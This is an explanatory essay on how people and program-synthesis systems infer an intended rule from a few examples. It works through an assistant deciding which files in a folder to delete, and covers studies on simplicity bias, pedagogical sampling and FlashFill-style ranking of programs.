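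When ordinary bugs and exceptions appeared in a constant mixture, 48% of people were applying the one-feature rule to every bug by the third of five rounds, and only 25% had also learned the exceptions. At the final test, 30% still used the one-feature rule alone, even after receiving feedback on 60 exceptions.

The order of the examples made a large difference. With the constant mixture, 44% of people ended up with the full rule. This rose to 65% when there were no exceptions at first and they gradually became more common, and fell to 19% when they were common at first and gradually disappeared. So people do not always choose the simplest rule that fits, since a sizeable minority stop at an even simpler rule that is wrong in a quarter of cases. A demonstrator who includes one or two exceptions among many ordinary cases can't assume that another person would notice them.

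### Explanations with fewer causes

Psychologists have also studied simplicity in everyday explanations, where they usually measure it by the number of causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) described an alien with two symptoms. A single disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

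When asked why, 17% of these people mentioned simplicity, 39% said that one disease was sufficient, and 39% said that one disease was more probable. The last group would be right if the diseases were equally common and each affected fewer than half of all aliens. Lombrozo therefore told participants in later experiments how common each disease was. They needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour the two-disease explanation, but they did favour it when it was clearly more probable. Committing to a simple but unlikely explanation also led people to overestimate how common its cause was.

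Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, trace part of this bias to a specific oversight, which is that people neglect the causes an explanation says are absent. One of their examples is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would cause the first and a winding malfunction the second. Suppose that each fault occurs independently in 80% of the clocks. The full probabilities are:

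- Misplaced plugs and neither of the other faults: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%.
- Both of the other faults and no misplaced plugs: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%.

The explanation with two causes is four times as probable. But if someone leaves out the absent faults, the single cause looks more probable, at 80% against 64%.

In the first study, with 291 participants, each explanation stated which faults were absent. People asked to explain a clock's problems still rated the single cause as more probable on average, even when all the faults were common. The researchers could classify 96 people's answers to this question. Of these people, 43% favoured the single cause whether the faults were rare or common, and only 14% switched when they should have. The bias shrank in later studies, in which the absence of a cause visibly changed the outcome.

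The same oversight could affect how someone reads the deletions. P mentions only PDFs, but it is also part of the rule that a file's age doesn't matter. In the office records, file type mattered in seven of the ten clean-ups, age in nine, and both together in six. A learner who overlooked the conditions a rule leaves out would compare 70% for "PDF" and 90% for "old" with 60% for "old PDF", and rank PO last, although it was the most common of the three rules. The experiments were about causes, not deletion rules, so we can only guess whether people would make this mistake with the folder.

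Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison suggest that people like simple explanations because they like efficiency. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, they ran seven experiments in which 2,820 participants judged simple and complex methods either as explanations of an outcome or as ways to produce it. The two kinds of judgment followed similar patterns. People favoured the simple method when they had no statistics about the causes, but the preference often shrank or reversed when they learned how common or reliable the causes were.

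This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring what people want, because some participants were judging ways of getting something done. But the methods they compared all led to the same outcome, whereas P, O and PO leave the folder in three different states. We can't infer which state a person wants from their preference for efficiency.

The preference for fewer causes also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults who compared a simple and a complex explanation. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two separate effects. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* presents evidence that people prefer an explanation to be about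 as complex as the event it explains.

### Guessing a rule and having one

All of these experiments are limited as evidence about demonstrations, because the participants started with examples or an event and looked for an explanation, while a demonstrator starts with the rule. If the person with the folder means PO, it makes no difference to them how hard PO would be for someone else to guess.

How easily people find a rule may also be a poor guide to how often they want it. The list rule that half of the participants never found picks out certain elements, changes their order and inserts a constant. Someone who rearranges the columns of a spreadsheet every week may want exactly that. The researchers or puzzle designers chose which rules to include, so the results can't show how often people want each kind. For the folder, the ten earlier clean-ups are better evidence of this than any of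 these studies.

The experiments give some idea of how another person might interpret the three deletions, which would be useful if demonstrators chose their examples with such a person in mind. Testing whether they do requires participants who already know the rule, as in experiments on teaching. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task does not test this, because its participants are also trying to discover a rule that only the experimenter knows.

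## What does the choice of examples reveal about the rule?

So far, the assistant has used the three deletions only to discard rules that don't fit them. But someone who wanted all 40 PDFs gone could also have chosen from the 30 recent ones. If they had picked three PDFs at random, the chance that all three would be old is only 1 in 64. Whether this should count against P depends on how the person chose those files.

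### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied this kind of inference with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, perhaps the odd numbers or those between 30 and 45. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and estimates how likely the program is to accept others. Eight people played, rating 30 test numbers.

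After seeing only 16, people rated most test numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers that resembled 16, such as 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only powers of two, although "even numbers" fits those examples just as well. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they chose multiples of ten over multiples of five. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which suggest no neat rule, they accepted numbers in roughly the same range.

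The size principle explains the jump from vague ratings to near certainty. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so if the program accepts the even numbers, a random draw produces 16 with a probability of 1/50. There are only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so under that rule the probability is 1/6. In general, if a rule h covers |h| cases, and n examples are independent random draws from them, then

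Pr(examples | h) = (1 ÷ |h|)^n

provided that h covers every example. Otherwise the likelihood is 0. A single example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 8, and four examples favour it by about 4,800.

The size principle still has to be combined with a suitable prior. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only four numbers, so it makes the same four examples five times as likely as "powers of two" does, yet people ignore it. Tenenbaum's model leaves out such rules. Its 5,083 hypotheses are ranges of consecutive numbers and familiar properties such as being prime or a multiple of three. He describes the rules people preferred as the most specific ones that also meet "some criterion of psychological simplicity".

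The full model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that only checked whether a rule fitted the examples explained 74%, and one that always took the smallest consistent rule explained 47%. The ratings came from only eight people, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses himself. But he found a similar pattern when people learned made-up words from photographs. After one labelled picture, they extended the word loosely to similar things. After three pictures, of dalmatians for example, they settled on the most specific category.

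### Three old PDFs as random draws

In the original folder, P covers 40 files, O covers 20 and PO covers 10. If the person drew each file at random from those their rule covers, the probability of drawing a given old PDF is 1/40 under P, 1/20 under O and 1/10 under PO. For three old PDFs, the likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64. The simplicity prior weights the rules 4 : 4 : 1, so the posteriors are in the ratio 4 : 32 : 64.

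| Old PDFs deleted so far | P | O | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 79% |

PO is the longest of the three rules, and after three deletions it is also the most probable. A fourth old PDF, which would be worthless if the examples only eliminated rules, now raises it further. (The calculation allows the same file to come up twice. Excluding that gives 3%, 29% and 68%.)

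This result still depends on how strongly the prior favours short rules. With the prior that measures length in bits instead of symbols, the posteriors after three deletions are 8% for P, 62% for O and 31% for PO, so O would be the most probable rule.

It also assumes that the examples are random draws. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways examples can arise. In *weak sampling*, someone picks a case without regard to the rule and then reports whether the rule covers it. The deletions fit this description if the person just started at the top of the list. In *strong sampling*, the examples are drawn at random from the cases the rule covers, which gives the size principle. In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher picks examples to help a learner find the rule.

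### Teachers and learners

A teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from an example, and the learner has to work out why the teacher chose it. Shafto and colleagues express this as two equations, in which d is a set of examples and h is a rule:

Pr_teacher(d | h) ∝ Pr_learner(h | d)^α

Pr_learner(h | d) ∝ Pr_teacher(d | h) × Pr(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first equation describes a teacher who favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. The number α sets how strong this preference is. At 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit, and at very high values the teacher always picks the best ones. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who expects such a teacher.

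Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, calculate what a learner would infer, work out which examples a teacher would then prefer, and repeat until nothing changes. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this method finds. So a teacher and a learner who begin with different assumptions might end up with different conventions.

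Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles on a board. Teachers saw a rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help a learner draw it. Two inside points in opposite corners are much more useful than two in the middle, and the model predicts that teachers will choose the corners. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points marked by the 18 students who taught were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the rectangle's edge.

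When students in the role of learner believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw it with those points in its corners. Students who picked the points themselves and then found out whether each was inside showed no such tendency. Students in both roles worked without a real partner, so the experiment measured how people expect teaching to work, not how well one person's examples inform another.

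A teacher may also prefer one group of examples to another when the two are equally likely under the size principle. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues compare two sequences of examples of "even number", which are 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Drawing at random with replacement from a finite list of even numbers is equally likely to produce either sequence. A teacher would choose the second, because a learner who saw only 2s might conclude that the rule was "the number 2".

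For the same reason, a helpful person who wanted every PDF gone would include a recent one among the first three examples, but someone who wasn't thinking about the assistant might start with three old ones.

### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they know someone will learn from them. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told half of them just to reach a named goal, and the others to show a partner which goal held the reward. Several routes were equally short, but some made the destination clear earlier. For two of the goals, people who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

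In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour was either harmless or carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which was which. Those showing the task visited a wider range of harmless colours than those only doing it, and sometimes walked back and forth over them. On average they returned to a tile 1.38 times per round, against 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers what an agent values from its behaviour. The algorithm recovered the values better from showing than from doing, even though it has no built-in model of teaching.

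People also learn more from deliberate demonstrations. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues' *Communication in Action* (2020), new participants watched one of these routes and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator was trying to show which colours were safe, and a further 1.14 times as high when participants knew the route was meant to communicate. In a second experiment, about hidden causes, that knowledge made no detectable difference. So the demonstrator's behaviour helped much more than the observer's interpretation of it.

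### What children copy

Infants seem to distinguish between an action someone chose and one that circumstances forced. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead were more likely to do the same if her hands had been free. If she had been holding a blanket around herself, the infants mostly used their hands. She had no other option while holding the blanket, but she may have had a reason to use her head when her hands were free.

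*Communication in Action* analyses a later version of the experiment, published by Király and colleagues in 2013, which also varied whether the adult addressed the infant first. The difference between free and occupied hands appeared only when the adult had addressed the infant. The paper describes a similar effect in four-year-olds who saw a block pick up paperclips. They tried harder to make other blocks do the same if the adult had said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had put the block on the clips deliberately but silently. Three-year-olds did not show this effect.

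Older children may also copy steps that have no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless actions. When the box was transparent and the children could see that these actions did nothing, they still copied them, while young chimpanzees skipped them. Psychologists disagree about why, but the children may have assumed that an adult wouldn't demonstrate a step without a purpose.

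An assistant could make the same mistake with the folder if all three deleted files happened to come from the same client. If it treated every shared property as intentional, it would restrict the rule to that client's old PDFs.

### From a table of rules to a guess

Programming by example, in which software writes a program from a user's input-output examples, is a practical test of these ideas. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) treats the user as a speaker and the software as a listener, using a framework from linguistics called Rational Speech Acts. Suppose there are three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If a friend says "the one with glasses", you will probably choose the face with only glasses, because your friend could have mentioned the hat.

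The calculation starts with a table of programs against examples. For the folder, it looks like this:

| Example | P | O | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old PDF | fits | fits | fits |
| Delete a recent PDF | fits | | |
| Delete an old file of another type | | fits | |

1. The *literal listener* divides its belief equally among the rules that fit. After the deletion of an old PDF, each rule has a probability of 1/3. After the deletion of a recent PDF, P has a probability of 1.
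2. The *speaker* picks each example in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the speaker's rule. For someone who means P, an old PDF scores 1/3 and a recent PDF scores 1, so they pick an old PDF a quarter of the time. The same goes for someone who means O. Someone who means PO can only delete old PDFs.
3. The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. With equal priors, an old PDF gives P, O and PO weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which become 17%, 17% and 67%.

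For three deletions, Pu and colleagues' method multiplies the speaker's probabilities step by step, so the likelihoods are 1/64 for P, 1/64 for O and 1 for PO. With the simplicity prior in the last step, the posteriors are 6% for P, 6% for O and 89% for PO.

This conclusion depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose they could just as easily have marked files to keep. Someone who meant PO would then often have marked a recent PDF or an old spreadsheet, so they would be less likely to start with three old PDFs. Adding those two options to the table reduces the probability of PO to 25%.

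| How the person picked the three files | P | O | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were first in the list, whatever the rule | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| At random from the files the rule covers | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| To be informative, by deleting files only | 6% | 6% | 89% |
| To be informative, by deleting files or marking them to keep | 38% | 38% | 25% |

All four rows use the same demonstrations and the same simplicity prior. If the assistant still considers the first two explanations equally likely after seeing which files the person deleted, it should average their rows. O and PO then each get about 38%.

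### Does it help real users?

Pu and colleagues recruited 55 people online and analysed the 48 who passed a quiz on the instructions. Each person saw ten patterns of coloured symbols on a 7-by-7 grid. The software could produce 17,976 patterns. For each one they saw, people placed as few symbols as they could to get two "robots", a literal listener and a pragmatic one, to reproduce it. Both robots displayed a new guess after every symbol.

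People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier. Several said they could mark only the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, but had to add blank squares for the literal one to show where the pattern ended. People also became more efficient with practice, so some of the benefit may have come from learning how the robots behaved.

A literal listener is a weak baseline, because most real systems somehow rank the programs that fit. Pu and colleagues therefore also tried a listener with a hand-made prior that favoured patterns with fewer symbols, and then patterns with fewer kinds of symbol. A simulated speaker needed 3.8 symbols on average with this listener and 3.34 with the pragmatic one. The gap is modest, even though the simulated speaker was exactly the kind the pragmatic listener was designed for.

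*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) reports a study with 30 people. Regular expressions are patterns that describe sets of text strings, such as "any number of ones followed by a single zero". Each participant tried to communicate four of them, by giving example strings, to both a pragmatic and a non-pragmatic system, which chose among 350 expressions. Half of the participants could give only matching strings, and the other half could also give non-matching ones.

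When people could give only matching strings, they succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic system and 29 of 60 with the other. When they could also give strings that did not match, the success rates were 98% and 97%, not a significant difference. Across both groups, the median number of examples per task was two with the pragmatic system and five with the other.

The results suggest that a system given negative examples has much less need to infer why the user chose particular examples. But participants found negative examples harder to think of, and with the pragmatic system they gave 4.9 times as many positive examples as negative ones.

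The researchers could not use a preference for the shortest expression as their baseline, because a system with that preference would always return the expression that accepts every string of zeros and ones, whatever matching strings it was given. Their non-pragmatic system instead picked at random among the expressions that fit the examples. The study therefore shows that the pragmatic system does better than random choice and that simplicity alone can fail, but it doesn't show how a well-designed ranking would perform.

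In both studies, participants could see the system's current guess and correct it with another example. If an assistant deletes the remaining files right after the third example, the person can't check or correct its guess first.

### Making the calculation practical

The full calculation compares every program with every other program and every possible example, which takes too long when there are many of them. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do the slow work in advance. The method simulates speakers and listeners, records how the pragmatic listener ranks the programs that fit, and combines these rankings into a single fixed order. The system then finds some programs that fit a user's examples and proposes the highest-ranked one. In a test with eight people, it found the intended regular expression in 93.75% of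 cases, compared with 65.63% for a literal listener.

They also prove that a fixed order reproduces the pragmatic listener's ranking exactly when there is only one example. The folder example shows why. After a single example, the literal listener gives the same probability to every rule that fits. In the speaker's step, those rules differ only in the total score of all the examples available for each one, which is 4/3 for P, 4/3 for O and 1/3 for PO. These totals don't depend on which example the person gave. A lower total means a higher rank, so PO always comes first if it fits.

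For a single example, interpreting the user's choice amounts to replacing a ranking of programs by length with another fixed ranking. With several examples, a fixed ranking is only an approximation, because the pragmatic listener may rank one program above another after some sets of examples and below it after others.

*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) also avoids the full table, but by training neural networks through self-play on examples chosen to be informative about the program.

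### Examples that mislead

Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960, shows what can happen when an example is not representative. The experimenter says that 2-4-6 fits a rule, and the participant tries to discover it by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. The rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". Most people settle on a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Only six of the original 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

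Psychologists often cite this as a failure to test one's own ideas, and many participants did propose triples such as 8-10-12, which fit both rules and so can't distinguish them. But the initial guess is reasonable if 2-4-6 is a random draw from the triples that fit the rule. With numbers up to 100, there are 161,700 increasing triples, and only 48 of them consist of even numbers that go up by two. Under the size principle, 2-4-6 would therefore favour the narrow rule by a factor of about 3,400. Wason had picked a triple that suggested narrower rules, so the size principle gives the wrong answer.

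The triples that participants proposed also provide no evidence about the rule's size. Confirming 8-10-12 is weak sampling, because the participant chose the triple and the rule determined only the experimenter's reply. An assistant that proposes files and asks whether to delete them also chooses the examples, so it should not treat each "yes" as a random draw from the files the person's rule covers.

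Demonstrators who mean to help don't choose examples at random either. According to *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people who taught regular expressions gave examples in clusters. Each example depended on the ones before it, and the order mattered. A learner that treats such examples as independent may count the same evidence several times. If the person had deleted three old PDFs from one subfolder, for instance, the assistant would make this mistake by treating each deletion as separate evidence about the rule.

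A demonstrator and a learner may also perceive a situation differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) studied the effects of such differences using a cooperative teaching game. The differences hindered teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

When a learner doesn't know whether someone is teaching, the direction of its error matters. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches a person cross a park and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The paved route and the grass are equally convenient. If walking on the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is just getting across, takes either route with equal probability, while a *pedagogic* person, who wants to inform the robot, always takes the grass.

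Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits, and the person takes the paved route. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, now gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot, which assumes a teacher, is certain of it. If the grass is allowed and the person isn't thinking about the robot, the person will still take the paved route half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then wrongly be certain that the grass is off limits.

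Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game in which the human and the robot share the same payoff. Let U be that payoff, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that respond optimally to each. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

- The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with R₀ as a literal human would.
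- The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

It follows that treating a teacher as a literal person is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

They then used routes from the coloured-tile experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly so. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

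One reason may be that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

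Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making stronger assumptions about the teacher.

Milli and Dragan use "literal" differently from program synthesis, where a literal listener only checks which rules fit. Their literal robot expects people to pursue their goals without thinking of an audience. For the folder, the closest equivalent is an assistant that treats the deletions as random draws from the files the person wants gone, which gives PO 64%. A pedagogic assistant gives it 89%. Milli and Dragan's results favour the more cautious 64%, but neither figure applies if the person just started at the top of the list.

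In this folder, reading too much into the examples is fairly safe, because it favours the narrowest rule and so leaves files in place. In another task, the same inference could do harm. Suppose the person had copied three old PDFs to a backup drive, asked the assistant to save the rest, and planned to wipe the disk afterwards. If they meant all the PDFs and the assistant saved only the old ones, the 30 recent ones would be lost.

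## Does the shortest program match what users want?

In programming by example, researchers can check whether a simple rule does what the user wanted. Someone reformatting a spreadsheet column usually knows the right output for every row, so researchers can give a system the first row or two, let it write a program, and compare the program's output with the right answers for the other rows.

The best-known system of this kind is FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user types an output or two, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the original design, which followed a study of Excel help forums. In one thread, a user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from longer strings. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed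 on the user's second row. The next program looked for the first hyphen and failed on the third row. The expert's third program satisfied the user.

According to Ellis and Gulwani's *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017), Microsoft refused to release FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

### How FlashFill stores the consistent programs

A FlashFill program mostly joins pieces of text. Each piece is either a constant, which is the same in every row, or a string copied from the input. Even one example is consistent with a huge number of these programs. FlashFill stores them using *version-space algebra*, a way of representing and combining sets of consistent programs without listing each program.

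Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who had a column of names and gave the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". FlashFill handles it as follows:

1. It marks the ten positions in the output, from before the "M" to after the last "r".
2. It draws an arrow from each position to every later one. Each of the 45 arrows stands for a piece of the output, such as "Mr." or "oge".
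3. It labels each arrow with all the ways to produce that piece, either as a constant or by copying from the input.
4. Any route from the first position to the last, with one label chosen for each arrow, is a consistent program.

There are 256 routes, with many possible labels along each one. FlashFill finds over 1,000 ways to copy the single letter "r" and over 10,000 ways to copy "Roger", which combine into more than 10 million programs. But it stores the two lists separately, so they need only about 11,000 entries.

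If the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. A *ranking function* then scores each remaining program, and FlashFill proposes the highest-scoring one. It finds this program without examining every possibility, much as navigation software finds the shortest route.

### Constant or copy?

Gulwani's original ranking was a hand-designed version of Occam's razor. It favoured programs with fewer pieces, text copied from the input over constants, and broad classes of characters over narrow ones. Gulwani called some of these choices subjective, but found they worked well.

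Singh and Gulwani use three tasks to show why such preferences are not enough. In the first, the user wants "Mr. " in front of every name, so the "r" in "Mr." has to be a constant. But the example name, "Roger", begins and ends with an "r", ignoring capitals, so the "r" could instead be copied from the name. A program that copied the first letter in lower case would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon" and "John" into "Mj. John".

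In the second task, the user gives "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser". The "M" must be copied from the input, because a constant would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". A system that always treated single letters as constants would get the first task right and this one wrong.

In the third, the user wants the city from an address and gives the example "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145" → "Cambridge". The short rule "take the third word made of letters" fits this example, but for the address in the next row, "512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911", it returns "Los". Taking the text between the first two commas gives "Los Angeles".

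In each case, clues other than the program's length point to the right program. The "r" in "Mr." is a small part of the output and has constants on both sides. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is a capital in both the input and the output, and people often want to extract a first capital letter. "Cambridge" has a comma on each side.

### A ranking learned from users' tasks

Singh and Gulwani replaced the hand-made ranking with a weighted sum of clues. The sum still includes the number of pieces, as well as how common a text pattern is, whether a piece changes case, how long the piece is relative to the input and output, and whether its neighbours are constants.

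The researchers learned the weights from training tasks that each came with several examples, so nobody had to write the programs people had meant. A program counted as correct if it fitted all of a task's examples, and as incorrect if it fitted one but not the rest. The researchers adjusted the weights so that, in as many cases as possible, at least one correct program scored higher than every incorrect one.

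On 175 real tasks from help forums and the Excel team, the hand-made ranking needed an average of 4.17 examples per task, and the learned ranking needed 1.48. In one test on 123 tasks, the learned ranking solved 91 (74%) from a single example, while the hand-made ranking solved none. With up to two examples, the learned ranking solved 110 and the hand-made ranking solved 18.

The average of 4.17 understates how many examples the hand-made ranking needed, because each task had only five and the ranking had still not succeeded after all five on 72 of the 123 tasks. The learned ranking needed little training data. When trained on a fifth of the tasks, or about 35, it needed 1.52 examples on average.

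However, a ranking that never succeeds from one example may be a poor representative of simplicity in general. Later comparisons at Microsoft used other versions of the ranking.

### How much does length help?

In *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (2019), Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues trained a ranking of programs on 100 tasks and tested it on 640 others. The table shows the share of test tasks on which the top-ranked program was right.

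| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewer and shorter constants | 38% | 60% |
| Shortest, with fewer and shorter constants | 44% | 72% |
| Best learned ranking | 67% | 83% |
| Ranking in Microsoft's products, tuned by hand | 72% | 85% |

The hand-tuned ranking had an advantage because its designers had also tuned it on the test tasks. Developing it also took about two years of expert work.

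Simplicity is some evidence of what users want, since the combined simple ranking did twice as well as random weights when given one example. But the learned ranking got another 23% of the tasks right.

After one example, the shortest program is a constant that ignores the input, which would label every person in the column "Mr. Roger". Natarajan and colleagues excluded constant programs to give the shortest program a chance. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain report that the shortest program succeeded only 2.4% of the time with one example, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. Constant programs are a likely explanation, because the rate rose to 77.5% with two examples, and a second example with a different output rules out all such programs.

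The gap between rankings shrinks as users add examples. With four examples, the shortest program was right on 94.4% of Gulwani and Jain's tasks, and the program chosen by their learned ranking was right on 98.6%. By then few wrong programs still fit the examples, so it matters less how the system chooses among the programs that remain. Adding examples helps in this way only if they vary, as spreadsheet rows often do. The three deletions in the folder are too alike to have this effect.

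### Judging a program by its results

The rankings described so far mainly score the program itself and how it fits the user's examples. Ellis and Gulwani also looked at what each program does on the rows where the user has given no output.

In one task, the user gave the example "[CPT-00350" → "[CPT-00350]". A simple program adds a bracket to the end of every row, which turns another row, "[CPT-115]", into "[CPT-115]]". A longer program adds a bracket only where one is missing, so its outputs all have the same format. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* therefore describes a ranking that favours programs whose outputs fit a common pattern.

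The ranking also considers the steps a program takes. Given "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca", Microsoft's existing system took the "r" in "Dr." from the name, so it turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". A ranking learned only from program structure made the same mistake. The program's steps revealed the mistake because they copied overlapping parts of the input, which people rarely intend.

On string-editing tasks outside the training data, a ranking that used only program structure was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for one that used only the outputs and 83.5% for one that combined structure, outputs and steps. For extracting text from files, structure alone was right 49.9% of the time and outputs alone 68.2%. An assistant could likewise check which files in the folder each rule would delete, for example to see whether P would remove a report that somebody edited this morning.

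### Right outputs from the wrong rule

All these tests count a program as correct if it gives the right outputs on the available rows, even if it follows an unintended rule, as some solvers of the coloured-grid puzzles did. Gulwani describes a colleague who had a list of web addresses with the number of visits to each, and wanted to keep the count only if the address included a folder called "pictures". FlashFill's prototype had no symbol for "pictures", so it kept the count if the address contained at least six slashes. This got every row right because all the picture pages, and no others, happened to meet that condition. The rule would have failed on a picture page stored one folder higher up.

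This task resembles the folder example more than the "Mr. Roger" example does, because the user had to convey which cases a change applies to. *ValiAssist* describes a similar difficulty in teaching. When an instructor corrects the feedback on one student's program, the correction shows what to change, but not which other students' feedback needs the same change.

### Programming by example with language models

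FlashFill can only write programs in its own small language. A language model can write them in Python, and its training on human text and code might make it better at predicting what people usually want.

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that models trained on general text and code were poor at programming by example without further training. They then trained a 33-billion-parameter model on a large set of problems that another language model had generated from a small hand-made set. The system sampled many programs and discarded those that did not fit the examples. It was right on 82% of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill.

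In another 6% of the tasks, the model wrote a correct program but the system returned a different one that also fitted the examples. So most of the gain came from finding good candidates, and some ambiguity remained. The probability that the model gave the correct program after seeing the examples predicted how many attempts the model needed better than the program's length, which was a poor guide.

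The results also depended on training with similar problems. A smaller model got 76% of text-editing tasks right when trained on problems from the same collection, and 59% when trained on problems from an easier one.

Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, on rearranging tables. It scored about 80%, with partial credit, compared with 57% and 47% for two conventional systems. But it could still mistake a coincidence for the rule. In one task, the user wanted only the last entry from each row. The second column of the example table happened to contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o wrote a program that used these numbers as positions in the output. The program crashed on the test table, where that column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

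If a model gave sensible probabilities to the alternatives, users could at least tell when a guess was risky. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, tested this in a system that can also request more outputs. They sampled programs from six open models, grouped those that behaved alike on a set of test inputs, and estimated probabilities from the groups. For every model, the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied.

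The six models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Chan and Cotterell also point out that the correct answers came from a coding benchmark and may not be the programs people would find most plausible. The models' probabilities might be more accurate for what users want, but this experiment didn't measure that.

### Is a learned ranking still a simplicity measure?

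A defender of simplicity could reply that the learned rankings only show that earlier researchers measured length in the wrong language. A code based on the office's clean-up records made PO the shortest rule, and a language fitted to Excel users could likewise make the programs they intend the shortest. In that language, "Mr. " might be a single symbol and "the text between two commas" might take only two or three. The shortest program could then be right in all three of Singh and Gulwani's tasks.

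This reply works for a ranking that depends only on the program, but less well for one that also considers the data. The program that adds a closing bracket is a good choice if every row lacks one and a bad choice if some rows already have one, but its length in a fixed language is the same either way. The defender could add that outputs with a common pattern are simple too. That may be true, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give the simplicity of the outputs relative to that of the program, and Ellis and Gulwani learned those weights from users' tasks.

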